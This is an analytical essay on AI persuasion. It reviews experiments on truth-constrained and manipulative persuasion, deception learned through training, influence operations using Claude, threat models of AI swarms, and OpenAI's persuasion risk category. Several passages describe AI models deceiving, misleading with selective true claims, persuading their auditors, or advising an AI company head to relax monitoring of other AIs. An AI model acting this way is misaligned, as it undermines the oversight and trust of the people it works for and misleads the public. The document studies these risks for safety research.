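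The filter in effect selected for manipulation that it didn't detect, as Kumar and Garrabrant had warned could happen. Standard tests for toxicity and for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, often showed little change, so developers who relied on them would have misjudged their model. But that doesn't show that the model was trying to deceive them, since selection alone can produce behaviour that tests miss.

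The users were simulated, and the researchers designed their ratings to reward bad behaviour. Later work makes the general worry more credible. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) reports that a small amount of malicious feedback from ordinary users can make a model give false information to everyone. It also cites a 2025 OpenAI disclosure about sycophancy as a sign of the risks. Wei and colleagues' courtroom results show that the same pressure also works over several turns of argument.

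### Restricting a model to accurate claims

A persuader's builders could instead tell it to be truthful. The best evidence on whether this makes it less persuasive comes from conversations about conspiracy theories. Costello and others reported in 2024 that a language model could reduce people's belief in such theories. According to Jones and Bergen, Costello's team credited this partly to the model's familiarity with obscure versions of each theory and with the counterarguments.

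Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested whether AI can persuade people toward conspiracy theories as well as away from them. Across four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with an AI that argued either for or against it. The researchers then corrected any false claims, which brought belief below its starting level. The table shows the first three experiments, which all used GPT-4o, with belief measured on a scale from 0 to 100.

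| Version of GPT-4o | Change when arguing for | Change when arguing against | False claims, for / against (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5 / 11.8 |
| Standard | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8 / 4.5 |
| Standard, told to use only accurate claims | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9 / 4.0 |

Without the instruction to be accurate, GPT-4o was about as good at spreading conspiracy theories as at countering them. The instruction reduced its ability to spread them by more than 60%, but had no detectable effect on its ability to counter them. A rough calculation from the published confidence intervals suggests that the effect on countering them was between a gain of 1 point and a loss of 5 points.

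The instruction reduced persuasion in two ways. In about 15% of the conversations where GPT-4o was supposed to promote a theory, it didn't promote the theory and often argued against it. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. In the other conversations, GPT-4o did argue for the theory but was only 64% as effective as without the instruction. On these figures, the conversations in which it didn't promote the theory account for slightly more than half of the lost persuasion, and the weaker arguments account for the rest.

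This is encouraging for a persuader with a true case, which may do nearly as well without lying. A truthfulness rule also handicaps opponents who have a false case, if they follow it too. But these conspiracy theories are mostly claims about the past, and a fact-checking model rated 91% of them false. Much of the argument about advanced AI is about what future systems will do, which nobody can look up. An instruction to be accurate would therefore do less to restrain an AI that overstated or dismissed the danger.

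Costello and colleagues' fourth experiment tested newer models and allowed them to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief in the theories by 23.2 points, with 41% of its claims false. Gemini 3 Pro raised it by 16.1 points, with 89% false. These models differ in many ways, but the comparison gives no sign that models with a higher share of false claims persuade better. GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theory it was supposed to promote, and lowered belief by 14.0 points.

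GPT-5.2's behaviour matters for step 3 of the objection because it shows that a model can be very persuasive and still refuse instructions to mislead. The other three models complied in 88–97% of conversations, so developers can't count on a model refusing by default. The experiment also didn't test whether GPT-5.2 would still refuse after jailbreak-tuning, the method that removed GPT-4o's safeguards in the first experiment.

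### Whether manipulative tactics persuade better

If manipulation were much more effective than fair argument, a persuader that avoided it would be at a disadvantage. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind study, tested whether it is on 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. The researchers gave Gemini 3 Pro a hidden goal, such as getting someone to oppose a policy, put more money into a risky fund, or choose a particular food supplement. In one condition, its instructions told it to use manipulative tactics, including appeals to fear and guilt, false promises and false urgency. In another, they specified no tactics and told it not to deceive people or invent misinformation. A third group of participants read one-sided cards instead of talking to an AI.

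In the policy conversations, 30.3% of the model's replies contained a manipulative tactic when it was instructed to use such tactics, and 8.8% did when it wasn't. Yet the researchers detected no difference in how well the two versions changed people's views or got them to sign a petition, and both did better than the cards.

Manipulative instructions did help in some other cases. In finance, they made people more likely to strengthen a view they already leaned towards, but not to change sides or stake more money. In health, they led more people to switch supplements. Akbulut and colleagues measured tactics only in the policy conversations, so it isn't clear that manipulation caused these effects. The health instructions may have worked better for some other reason, since people found the model repetitive and less knowledgeable on that subject.

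Some tactics may even backfire. People were less likely to move towards the model's position in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely when it disparaged other groups or cast doubt on their surroundings. These correlations are exploratory, and the model may have appealed to guilt because it was already failing to persuade. Still, fear is an obvious tactic for a persuader whose subject is the possible end of the world, and these results give no evidence that it would help.

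This experiment is closer than the others to the persuasion the proposal calls for, because it includes policy questions and small real-world commitments. It suggests that a model loses little persuasiveness in these cases when it gives up manipulation. It doesn't show that honest persuasion works as well, because even the version told not to deceive people hid its goal from them. The results also differed between countries, especially between India and the other two, which matters because the proposal requires persuading several governments.

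### Misleading people with true statements

An accuracy rule doesn't stop a persuader from misleading people. Even when restricted to accurate claims, GPT-4o increased belief in conspiracy theories by 4.6 points, and by more when it complied. It could still pick out suggestive facts, leave out context, or place true claims side by side so that they implied something false. Psychologists call this paltering. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026), a classification of the ways language models deceive, separates fabrication, which is all an accuracy rule covers, from omission and from distortion by emphasis or framing.

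A persuader that is free to lie may rarely rely on misleading but true statements alone. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), AI and human persuaders tried to get people to choose wrong answers. The AI made false statements in 51% of its conversations and misleading but true ones in 37%. Across all 3,563 conversations, only 1.4% contained misleading statements without any false ones. But misleading statements were still associated with successful persuasion after the researchers controlled for flattery, false statements and other features, whereas false statements were not. Human and AI judges also agreed less on misleading statements than on any other category. A ban on lying could therefore push a persuader towards misleading people with true statements, which works at least as well and is harder to detect.

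Training can also teach this kind of selection. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning made a 3-billion-parameter model more persuasive, partly by teaching it principles of information design, the economic theory of what a sender should reveal.

The alternative is to penalise false beliefs in the listener, however they come about. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) proposes a measure that does this. In one task, a seller tries to get a buyer to view a house with five known features. After each message, a language model estimates what the buyer now believes about each feature, and the measure is the gap between those beliefs and the truth. If the house has no garage, a seller who lets the buyer assume it has one scores badly, even without saying anything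 false. This measure matched human judgements of deception better than four existing measures. When the researchers trained a model to reduce it, the model was 77.6% less deceptive than other models trained to follow instructions.

*Truth and Deception* (2026), a study in economic theory, suggests that both kinds of penalty have drawbacks. In its model, punishing literal untruths reduces the speaker's bias but makes messages noisier, so listeners end up with less precise beliefs. Words rarely fit the facts exactly, and a strictly literal statement can be less informative than a loose one. Punishing deception makes messages more informative but also more biased, in a way that listeners can predict.

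The harder problem for the persuasion proposal is that someone has to know the truth about everything that matters. This is easy for a house with five features. For AI policy, the builders would have to decide which facts a minister should know, including those that count against their own case, then estimate whether the minister ends up believing them and score the AI accordingly. So the best available method for preventing misleading omission depends on a model of the person being persuaded, even if persuasion itself doesn't.

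Wei and colleagues tried to make their prosecutor models honest when arguing from a fixed record. Training the models to detect fabrications did not reliably make them more honest. The best results came from combining guidance on fair strategies, a small amount of training on clean examples, and penalties for unfair tactics. This combination reduced the trade-off between persuasiveness and fairness but did not eliminate it. It gave the small models a balance of the two comparable to that of GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5.

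### Whether the deception spreads

The trained prosecutors kept fabricating when Wei and colleagues moved them to other persuasion tasks, such as selling a house viewing or persuading a patient to improve their diet. The larger of the two main models more than doubled its fabricated claims. Williams and colleagues also found that harmful behaviour learned in one setting often appeared in others. In both studies, though, the models were still trying to please or persuade the people they misled.

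Two studies give some reason to expect wider effects. Wei and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Hu and others in which deceptive behaviour sometimes spread to areas unrelated to the training. El and Zou cite work by Betley and others, who found that training a model on a narrow set of unsafe examples could make it harmful or deceptive elsewhere. A model rewarded for thousands of successful fabrications might generalise in a similar way.

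But none of these persuasion experiments shows a model learning to deceive its developers. They could have missed it, because they mainly measured what the models told customers, jurors and users. Researchers could test for it fairly cheaply by training two copies of a model to persuade, only one of them with a penalty for false claims, and then giving both some unrelated work, such as fixing software. They would plant errors that the models couldn't fix and check whether each model disclosed them in its report. If only the copy without the penalty hid its failures, the reward for successful lying would be the likely cause. If both did, the problem would be much more serious for anyone building an honest persuader, because penalizing false claims would not have prevented the deception.

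## Field evidence and threat models: whether mass persuasion could be catastrophic

None of the training experiments produced an AI that turned on its developers. But an AI persuader that always obeys could still do great harm if its operators want to misuse it. Whether persuasion is dangerous in itself depends much more on what happens after people change their minds than on how the AI persuaded them. A catastrophe here means something like a world war, a permanent dictatorship, or an irreversible loss of control over AI, not just a bad election result.

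### Changing a whole population's opinions

In the most familiar scenario, a government, party or company obtains a highly persuasive AI and uses it on much of the population. Opinions shift as the organization wants, and the shift lasts long enough for people to vote, protest or obey accordingly. The organization then uses the power it has gained to make the change permanent. Without that last step, this is ordinary politics, since voters who regret an election can usually reverse it at the next one.

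Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, describe a form of mass persuasion that doesn't need long conversations. They define a malicious swarm as a set of AI agents that keep persistent identities, work towards a shared goal while varying what they write, adapt to people's reactions, and need little human supervision. One person could run thousands of these personas and make a view seem to have support everywhere by having them post in communities that normally disagree. Schroeder and colleagues argue that people take their opinions from their peers more than from evidence, so no single post would have to be very convincing.

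In the most extreme case that Schroeder and colleagues describe, AI swarms spread doubt about electoral commissions, courts and statistics offices until the public accepts a postponed election or a rejected result. That would make the harm permanent. They say all of this depends on how platforms, media and governments respond.

### Winning over a few people

An AI could also cause a catastrophe by persuading one powerful person instead of the public. For example, the head of an AI company might consult an AI about everything from email to strategy, and stop checking its advice after it has been good for months. The AI could then recommend something subtly bad, such as relaxing the monitoring of the company's other AIs. Following that advice could give the AI, or someone who controls it, lasting access or authority.

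*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* calls the leaders of AI companies the first and most obvious targets. It argues that they would be easier to win over than most people, because their jobs select for people who expect AI to turn out well and because people favour things they helped to create. This is guesswork, and the same leaders also know more than most people about how AI can mislead.

*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive* argues that what matters is whether a person notices the AI's rare wrong advice and cares enough to investigate, and that it is a mistake to picture such an AI as a salesman. The targets need not be famous. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that an AI with bad objectives could use persuasion on its auditors.

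### Damaging a society's ability to correct its beliefs

Persuasion might also do lasting damage without anyone winning. Political and religious groups could use persuasive AI to make their own members' beliefs harder to change, for example by giving each member a companion that answers doubts as they arise. People on every side would learn that listening to a good argument is risky, because an AI may have designed it to work on them, and would judge messages by whether the speaker seems to be on their side. Society would be slower to notice its mistakes, and if it faced a pandemic, the threat of war or a dangerous AI, it might fail to agree on the facts in time to act. The later crisis would cause the catastrophe, but persuasion would have made it more likely.

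Schroeder and colleagues describe two ways in which influence campaigns could contribute to this without changing many minds directly. One is to fill the web with text that AI companies will later train on. They think the pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network is already doing this, because it repeats its articles across hundreds of domains that are awkward to read and have few human visitors. If people then asked a chatbot to check a false claim, it might repeat the claim.

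The other is to destroy trust. If people realise that much of what they read online comes from machines, they may stop believing real people too. Some operators may even want the public to discover their campaigns, since an exposed campaign can cause as much confusion as a successful one. But people might return to professional journalism and other accountable sources, which Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge would make society more resilient. Nobody knows which reaction would be stronger.

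### Small effects

*Don't Panic Yet*, an assessment of the evidence on generative AI and elections, cites a survey in which 79% of AI researchers were significantly or extremely concerned about AI manipulating public opinion on a large scale. But their expertise is in AI, and some prominent researchers on public opinion are much less concerned. In *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026), Nyhan, Pan, Siegel and Velez write that such fears are likely to outstrip reality. They expect AI mostly to reinforce what people already do and read, and lasting change in public opinion to remain difficult at scale.

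Research on campaigns gives sceptics some support. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, whose work Hackenburg and colleagues cite, ran 59 randomised experiments on political advertising and found small effects regardless of the message, the sender or the audience. Schroeder and colleagues, who are far from sceptics, describe the large covert campaign that Russia's Internet Research Agency ran on Twitter in 2016. Just 1% of users saw 70% of its content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout.

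One reply is that an AI, unlike an advertisement, can answer back. But the large shifts in the 2026 experiments had mostly faded within a year, so the lasting effect was much closer to what the sceptics expect. Schroeder and colleagues reply that the Russian campaign depended on human staff, who are expensive and test new messages slowly, and that it also aimed to spread distrust, which a campaign can do without changing anyone's vote.

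### Reach and attention

A persuader also has to reach an audience. Ben Tappin, who worked on the 2026 experiments, has argued that exposure matters more than persuasiveness in digital mass persuasion. The number of people who see a message varies far more than the message's effect on each of them.

An illustrative calculation shows how much this matters. If a campaign reaches a share *r* of the electorate and moves each person by *d* points, the average attitude moves by *r* × *d* points. The table uses the 2026 figures for *d*, which are 12.9 points immediately and 1.9 points after five to ten months.

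| Share of electorate reached | Average shift at once (points) | Average shift months later (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.26 | 0.04 |
| 10% | 1.3 | 0.19 |
| 50% | 6.5 | 0.95 |

These estimates assume that everyone reached has one full conversation and responds like the paid volunteers in the experiments, that every conversation pushes in the same direction, and that nobody argues back afterwards. They also assume that people outside the campaign's reach don't change their views. The last assumption could make the estimates too low, because people who have changed their minds may persuade their friends. The others probably make them too high. Given the confidence interval for the long-term figure, the lasting shift at 50% reach could be anywhere from 0.2 to 1.65 points.

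A change in someone's attitude score may not change their vote. Someone who moves from 80 to 93 in support of a policy was probably going to vote for it anyway, while someone who moves from 45 to 58 might switch sides. Most elections are also about parties and candidates, not single policies.

Reaching even 2% of voters is hard. In a country with 50 million voters, it means a million conversations. At the 14 minutes typical of the experiments, these would take about 233,000 hours of people's time, and reaching half the electorate would take 5.8 million hours. Running the AI costs little, but the campaign has to get people to stay and talk. Hackenburg and colleagues accept that this is difficult outside a paid survey, and that identity checks on online platforms may keep an AI from reaching many of the people it is meant to persuade.

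The obstacle is much smaller for a company that runs a popular chatbot, or a government that controls the company, because neither would need to recruit an audience. Hundreds of millions of people already talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, sometimes about politics.

An AI persuader could also talk to the same people repeatedly. Suppose that 40% of the 12.9-point effect survives each month, roughly the share that remained after one month in the 2025 study of AI persuasion, and that the effects of separate conversations add up. Someone who had one conversation a month would eventually be 21.5 points from their original view right after each conversation and 8.6 points from it right before the next. Real effects would probably add up to less, because the arguments would become familiar and people can't move beyond the end of the scale. Nobody has tested this, and Hackenburg and colleagues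 list repeated conversations among the questions for future research. But if repetition works even half as well as in this calculation, a single-conversation estimate is a poor measure of the danger from an AI that people use every week.

### Rival persuaders

If both sides of a dispute use equally good AI, their efforts might cancel out except for any difference in reach. Under the assumptions above, a campaign that reaches 50% of voters against a rival that reaches 40% gains only 1.3 points immediately and 0.19 points later.

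Schroeder and colleagues doubt that honest AI swarms could neutralise malicious ones. Social media often rewards outrage, fear and group identity, and honest campaigners have ethical reasons not to use deception or impersonation. The experiments on truthfulness and manipulative tactics suggest that once a conversation has begun, an AI with a good case may lose little persuasiveness by being honest. But those experiments didn't test whether honest messages can attract attention in a crowded feed, where Schroeder and colleagues expect them to lose.

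The companies that supply the AI pose a more serious problem. Hackenburg and colleagues note that even if every campaign had equal access to the models, a supplier could tilt a contest by choosing which positions its models will argue for. Rival campaigns' efforts can't cancel out if they all depend on a company that favours one of them.

Opposing campaigns can still damage a society's ability to correct its beliefs when their effects on average opinion cancel out. If each campaign makes its own supporters more certain, average opinion may stay the same while the two groups become less able to agree.

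### Whether people are hard to fool

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier is the best-known defender of the view that people are hard to fool. Part of the case is evolutionary. If strangers could easily talk people into acting against their own interests, others would have exploited this long before computers existed, and more suspicious people would have done better. People may also profess beliefs they don't act on, for instance to show loyalty to a group, so a shift on a survey scale may overstate how much anyone has changed.

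This argument is strongest against the idea that a short conversation with an unfamiliar AI could make people do something drastic. It is weaker for policies that people know and care little about. The experiments found large shifts in opinion on such policies, and listeners mostly failed to notice false claims. Knowing that a machine wrote a message may not help much either, since Hackenburg and colleagues cite research that found labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive.

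Human caution also depends on cues that an AI can supply. People trust an adviser who has been right before, and an AI assistant can be right thousands of times before it gives its first bad advice. They also trust a claim more when many independent sources agree on it, and an AI swarm fakes that agreement. So evolved caution protects people better against a stranger with a pamphlet than against an assistant they have relied on for two years.

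### What has happened outside the laboratory

The public evidence so far mostly supports the sceptics. More than 100 independent experts, including nominees from over 30 countries, guided *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a broad assessment of general-purpose AI's capabilities and risks. According to a law-firm summary, Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, the report concludes that AI-generated content can measurably change beliefs in experiments, but that there is still little evidence of it manipulating people at scale.

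AI companies have more direct evidence, because they can see what some propagandists ask their models to do. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including several influence operations that used its Claude models. It grades some of them on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 (a campaign that stays within a single community on one platform) to 6 (a campaign that provokes a policy response or calls for violence).

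| Operation | What the operators used Claude for | Grade | What Anthropic could establish about the audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political posts in Kenya | Batches of 50 tweets posing as grassroots opinion | One | No real people reached beyond fake accounts and local influencers |
| Network linked to an Iranian opposition group | Impersonation, profiles of individuals, fake spokespeople | Two | Could not confirm how much engagement was genuine |
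| Iranian state propaganda bodies | Campaign plans, personas, articles in six languages | Three | Sympathetic channels on several platforms carried the material |
| Fake news in Bangladesh | At least 1,500 headlines and 300 invented stories | Three | No evidence of reach beyond the accounts that posted it |
| Russian state media | Articles, captions and broadcast scripts | None given | From about 2,000 views of one Telegram post to copy read on air |

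In these cases AI was much better at replacing staff than at attracting an audience. One person in rural Bangladesh ran the fake-news operation, rotating through 29 Claude accounts and scheduling videos months ahead. The people working for Russian state media could reach a real audience because their outlets already had one. This fits the forecast by Nyhan and colleagues that AI will help most with production and monitoring, especially for groups that previously lacked the capacity. They make one other exception to their scepticism, for states that control AI development and can build their preferred story into the technology.

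Weak models don't seem to explain the small audiences. Anthropic reports that the operators used its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and an Opus model performed best in the 2026 persuasion experiments. The operators may have had an older version, but most of them used the AI to write posts and articles rather than to hold the long conversations that worked so well in the laboratory.

The network linked to the Iranian opposition group is the main exception. According to Anthropic, its operators cloned a real activist's Telegram account and had Claude read about 8,400 of his posts to learn his style. The AI then held live political conversations with his contacts, who apparently didn't know they were talking to a machine. The operators also collected posts from more than 500 social media channels, analysed about 52,000 messages, and compiled psychological profiles of dozens of people inside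 Iran. They were using the trust a real person had earned to target selected individuals. The network's grade of two on the Breakout Scale may understate the danger, because the scale measures how widely a campaign spreads. A campaign aimed at thirty carefully chosen people would score low even if it convinced all of them.

None of these operations amounts to the swarms that Schroeder and colleagues fear. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), a study of African information ecosystems, reserves the term for groups of agents that adapt to feedback and pursue their objective with some autonomy. It ranks fake personas under human direction below swarms, and agents that revise their own intermediate goals above them. The Kenyan operation was not a swarm, because a person requested each batch of tweets. The Bangladeshi one ran with little supervision, but it followed a fixed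 routine. The Iranian opposition network came closest. Its shared agent kept a long-term memory and could keep producing material without a person directing each session, but a committee approved its work.

Hackenburg and colleagues also cite reports that election campaigns now use AI to hold two-way text conversations with voters. These campaigns have lists of phone numbers and a reason to measure results, so they may show sooner than covert operations whether the effects found in the laboratory also occur in the field.

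### What the record misses

Anthropic chose its cases because they were notable, so they don't show what misuse usually looks like. The company also sees only what people do with its own models, while a careful operator can run an open model on private computers. Even good data on views and shares would not show how many people changed their minds.

The biggest gap in the field evidence is that it leaves out campaigns nobody detected. An experiment by University of Zurich researchers, which became public in 2025, shows how easily a campaign can go unnoticed. The researchers posted AI-written comments in a Reddit debating forum without telling its members, who argued with the accounts as if they belonged to people. The forum's moderators learned about the experiment from the researchers, but a propagandist would not have told them.

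The absence of clear examples of harmful AI persuasion is stronger evidence against some harms than others. If an AI campaign had lastingly changed the opinions of tens of millions of people, polls would probably show the change even if nobody could trace the cause, so the absence is reasonable evidence that persuasion on this scale has not happened yet. It is weaker evidence about damage to a society's ability to correct its beliefs, because trust has been falling for many reasons and AI's share would be hard to isolate. It is almost no evidence about whether an AI has quietly influenced a dozen officials, because polls would not register that.

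### Why a few targets escape the arithmetic

The reach calculation also doesn't apply to those officials. An AI that advises a head of government already has the attention of the only person it needs to persuade. Its effect doesn't have to last for months if that person signs a document that afternoon, and average opinion doesn't have to change.

An AI can be likely to get the access it wants even if it fails to persuade most people. Suppose, for illustration, that any one of twenty people could grant that access, and that the AI has a 10% chance of persuading each of them. If the chances are independent, it has an 88% chance of persuading at least one. The chance falls to 61% if the organisation requires two of the twenty to agree, and to 32% if it requires three.

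Failed attempts also risk exposing the AI. If each person who resists has even a 5% chance of recognising the attempt and reporting it, an AI that approaches all twenty has about a 60% chance of being reported by someone. An AI that gives subtly bad advice may leave much less to report than one that makes an obvious pitch, so it matters a lot whether people check advice they have come to trust.

Supporters of the persuasion proposal have the same reason to concentrate on a few people. A small number of ministers and officials could restrain AI development without half the population first having a 14-minute conversation with a chatbot. But an honest persuader would need the same access and trust as a hostile one, so governments that gave it both would make themselves easier to attack. Requiring several people to check an AI's advice independently would slow both kinds of persuader. The delay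 should do less harm to an honest one with a good case, because its claims would survive the checks.

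## Company risk assessment: OpenAI's persuasion category, 2023 to 2026

OpenAI has changed sides in the dispute over whether persuasion is dangerous in itself. In December 2023 it named persuasion as one of four risks that could lead to catastrophe and promised not to release any model that scored too high. In April 2025 it removed persuasion from the list. OpenAI knows more than most about what its models can do, but it also profits from releasing them, so its reasons for the decision matter more here than the decision itself.

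### The 2023 scale

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) set out how the company would test its models for catastrophic risks, defined as those that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, or severely harm or kill many people. Besides persuasion, OpenAI tracked cybersecurity, weapons (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), and model autonomy, which included an AI's ability to copy itself and to do AI research.

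OpenAI graded persuasion by which kinds of human persuasion a model could reproduce at almost no cost. It reasoned that strong persuasion is rare because it takes people a lot of work, as in a one-to-one conversation or a highly polished podcast. On this view, a model can be dangerous if it matches human persuasion at low cost, even if it is no more persuasive than people.

| Level | What the model's content can match or do | Why OpenAI set the level there |
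|---|---|---|
| Low | A low-quality article | Such articles are already common and have little effect |
| Medium | Typical human writing, such as a newspaper op-ed, or a conversation with a randomly chosen person | Like hiring a large, very cheap and moderately skilled workforce |
| High | A "country-wide change agent" | Could dramatically affect elections |
| Critical | Convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their natural interest | Could help to control nation-states, extract secrets and interfere with democracy |

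OpenAI called these thresholds speculative and expected to refine them. The gap between medium and high is very wide. The canvassers and elite debaters whom AI beat in the 2026 experiments are more persuasive than a randomly chosen person, but few could change a country. Those who do usually have followers, an organisation and media access as well as conversational skill. An experiment with one listener at a time therefore can't show that a model has reached high. Today's models clearly exceed the description of medium, yet OpenAI could reasonably have kept scoring them as medium.

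OpenAI scored each model with and without safeguards. It could deploy a model only if the score with safeguards was medium or below, and could develop it further only if that score was high or below. OpenAI (2023) added that restricting a model to trusted users might be enough to lower the score.

This rule would have been a serious obstacle to the persuasion proposal. An AI able to change national policy would almost by definition reach the high level, even if it never said anything false or misleading, because the scale measures only persuasive effect. OpenAI could not have released such an AI to the public without safeguards that made it less effective, though it might have let a few trusted organisations use it.

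OpenAI also placed its tests for deception and social engineering (tricking people into giving up information or access) in the persuasion category. This grouping fits premise 2 of the objection, that deception and manipulation mainly require the same modelling as persuasion, but it is poor evidence for that premise. OpenAI explained that it grouped risks partly for operational efficiency and to keep the list short, and that it expected the categories to interact. It did not claim that a model that got better at one of these things would get better at the others.

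Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a prediction around this time that is more favourable to the proposal. He expected AI to be capable of superhuman persuasion "well before it is superhuman at general intelligence", The Decoder reported. If he is right, there may be a period in which an AI persuades extremely well but can't outdo people at most other things. A persuader could then be both strong enough and safe enough, which Yudkowsky's position rules out. However, the prediction was only a remark on Twitter, and Altman added that the result might be some "very strange outcomes".

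### Scores before the change

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists six releases for which the company had published its findings: GPT-4o, o1, Operator, o3-mini, deep research and GPT-4.5. If OpenAI followed its rule for releases, each scored low or medium for persuasion once its safeguards were in place.

Outside estimates were similar. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who has analysed both versions of the framework, had rated the November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo at about 1.5 for persuasion, on a scale from 1 (low) to 4 (critical). He repeated that estimate in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. By April 2025 he accepted that any decent model would probably be at least medium.

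The official scores may have been too low. OpenAI had promised to test versions of each model that it had fine-tuned for the misuse being tested. Zach Stein-Perlman, who follows AI companies' safety policies, writes in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the company ignored both this promise and its commitment to have independent auditors check the scores. Still, optimising a model for persuasion would probably not have raised its score from medium to high. In the 2025 experiments, choosing replies by their predicted persuasiveness added only a couple of points.

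### Version 2

In February 2025, in an update for the Paris AI summit, OpenAI (2025) said it was revising the framework, including its risk thresholds. It published the new version, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), on 15 April. The new version covers risks of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses.

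OpenAI now measures three Tracked Categories at each major release: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. To qualify, a capability must create a risk that meets five criteria, which OpenAI based partly on a similar framework by Meta.

- Plausible: someone can identify a causal path from frontier AI to a severe harm.
- Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
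- Severe: a plausible threat model in the area leads to severe harm as defined above.
- Net new: nobody could bring about the outcome with the tools of about 2021, at least not on that scale, at that cost, or with that kind of person behind it.
- Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm immediately, or no feasible measure could put it right.

OpenAI also created Research Categories for capabilities that don't meet all five criteria but could still contribute to severe harm, and promised to develop threat models and tests for them. These categories include nuclear and radiological capabilities but not persuasion, so OpenAI no longer commits to testing for persuasion before release or to publishing a score.

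In a short explanation, OpenAI pointed out that its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, prohibits people from using its products to manipulate political views. It said it would keep studying how persuasive its models are and investigating misuse such as influence operations. It argued that many of the problems need society-wide solutions, and mentioned its work with C2PA, which develops standards for showing where digital content came from. Finally, it wrote that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion", without naming the criterion they fail.

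Some of these measures fit the evidence poorly. Knowing where content came from helps most against faked pictures and recordings, but the large effects in the experiments came from text conversations, and labelling text as AI-generated doesn't seem to make it less persuasive.

The change also replaced a measure of capability with rules about propensity and use. The old tests measured how persuasive a model could be with its safeguards off. The Model Spec describes what a model should do, and the usage rules set out what customers may do with it. These rules can work well as long as the model and its users comply, but OpenAI could not use them to estimate the damage if a thief stole the model or a user removed its refusals through jailbreak-tuning.

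One of those usage rules restricts the use of OpenAI's tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and an AI that presses ministers to limit AI development would be lobbying. Supporters of the persuasion proposal would therefore probably need another company's model, an open model, or special permission from OpenAI.

### What happened to the tests for deception

Parts of the old persuasion category reappear elsewhere in version 2, although OpenAI did not describe them as transfers.

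| Part of the 2023 category | Where it appears in version 2 | What OpenAI may do about it |
|---|---|---|
| Changing people's views | Outside the framework | Model Spec, usage rules and misuse investigations |
| Deception | Undermining Safeguards, a Research Category, as one way a model might defeat the controls on it | Require safeguards that hold up against the deception |
| Social engineering | Long-range Autonomy, a Research Category, as one step in a long attack carried out without human direction | Require a report on safeguards against a misaligned model |

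The responses in the last two rows apply only if the model has reached the high or critical level in a Tracked Category. An AI that was very good at deceiving people but mediocre at biology, hacking and AI research would not trigger them. But in September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* named Astra as the company's first model to reach the critical level in cybersecurity, so Astra meets this condition.

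This arrangement separates deceiving the public from deceiving developers and gives much more attention to the latter, which makes sense if the main concern is loss of control. But the two may be hard to keep apart. An AI could weaken its safeguards without lying, by giving a tired safety team a one-sided set of true reasons to drop a slow check. OpenAI's listed ways of undermining safeguards are only examples, so this could also count. It is unclear whether anyone would test for it, because the company no longer treats persuasive ability as something to measure before release.

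### Persuasion against the five criteria

Persuasion easily meets the plausibility requirement, which is only that there be an identifiable path to severe harm. OpenAI itself described one in 2023, when it wrote that a model rated critical for persuasion could be a weapon for controlling nation-states. In another, an AI adviser talks the head of an AI company into relaxing the monitoring of other AIs.

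Measurability is a bigger problem. OpenAI asks for tests that closely track the potential for severe harm. Researchers can measure how far a conversation shifts the average listener's views to within a point or two, but a shift measured after fifteen minutes is a poor guide to severe harm, because most of it fades within a year and the danger depends on how many people the AI reaches and who they are. Testing for the critical level directly would mean trying to make people act against their own interests, which would be unethical when the stakes were serious.

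Persuasion probably fails this criterion currently, which is a good reason not to track it. But if measurement was the obstacle, OpenAI should have moved persuasion to the Research Categories instead of dropping it altogether, because it created them partly for capabilities that need more work before anyone can measure them rigorously.

OpenAI may have been thinking of severity instead, since its sentence about persuasion not fitting the criteria begins by saying that the framework covers risks that meet "a specific definition of severe harms". Whether persuasion meets that definition depends on the scenario. A stolen election might kill nobody, but a campaign that pushed two countries into war, or turned a population against a vaccine during a pandemic, could kill thousands.

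Like instructions for making a pathogen, which OpenAI tracks, persuasion can kill only if people act on it. The difference is one of degree, since a path from persuasion to mass death usually runs through more people, any of whom might refuse, and gives opponents more time to respond. The definition also leaves out some of the worst possibilities. A dictatorship that took power peacefully and lasted for generations might never cause a measurable loss on the scale OpenAI requires.

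Propaganda is old, but persuasion can still be net new under OpenAI's definition if AI changes its scale, its cost or the kind of actor capable of it. By a rough estimate from the experiments, reaching half of an electorate of 50 million takes 5.8 million hours of conversation. Using people would cost about £820 million at the hourly rate that Hackenburg and colleagues paid professional canvassers, or £70 million at the rate they paid laypeople, and would occupy more than 3,000 people full time for a year. A large state could do this without AI, though with less effect per conversation. A small extremist group could not, nor could a single rich person who wanted to keep it secret, so mass persuasion by either would be net new if they could get voters to talk to their AI.

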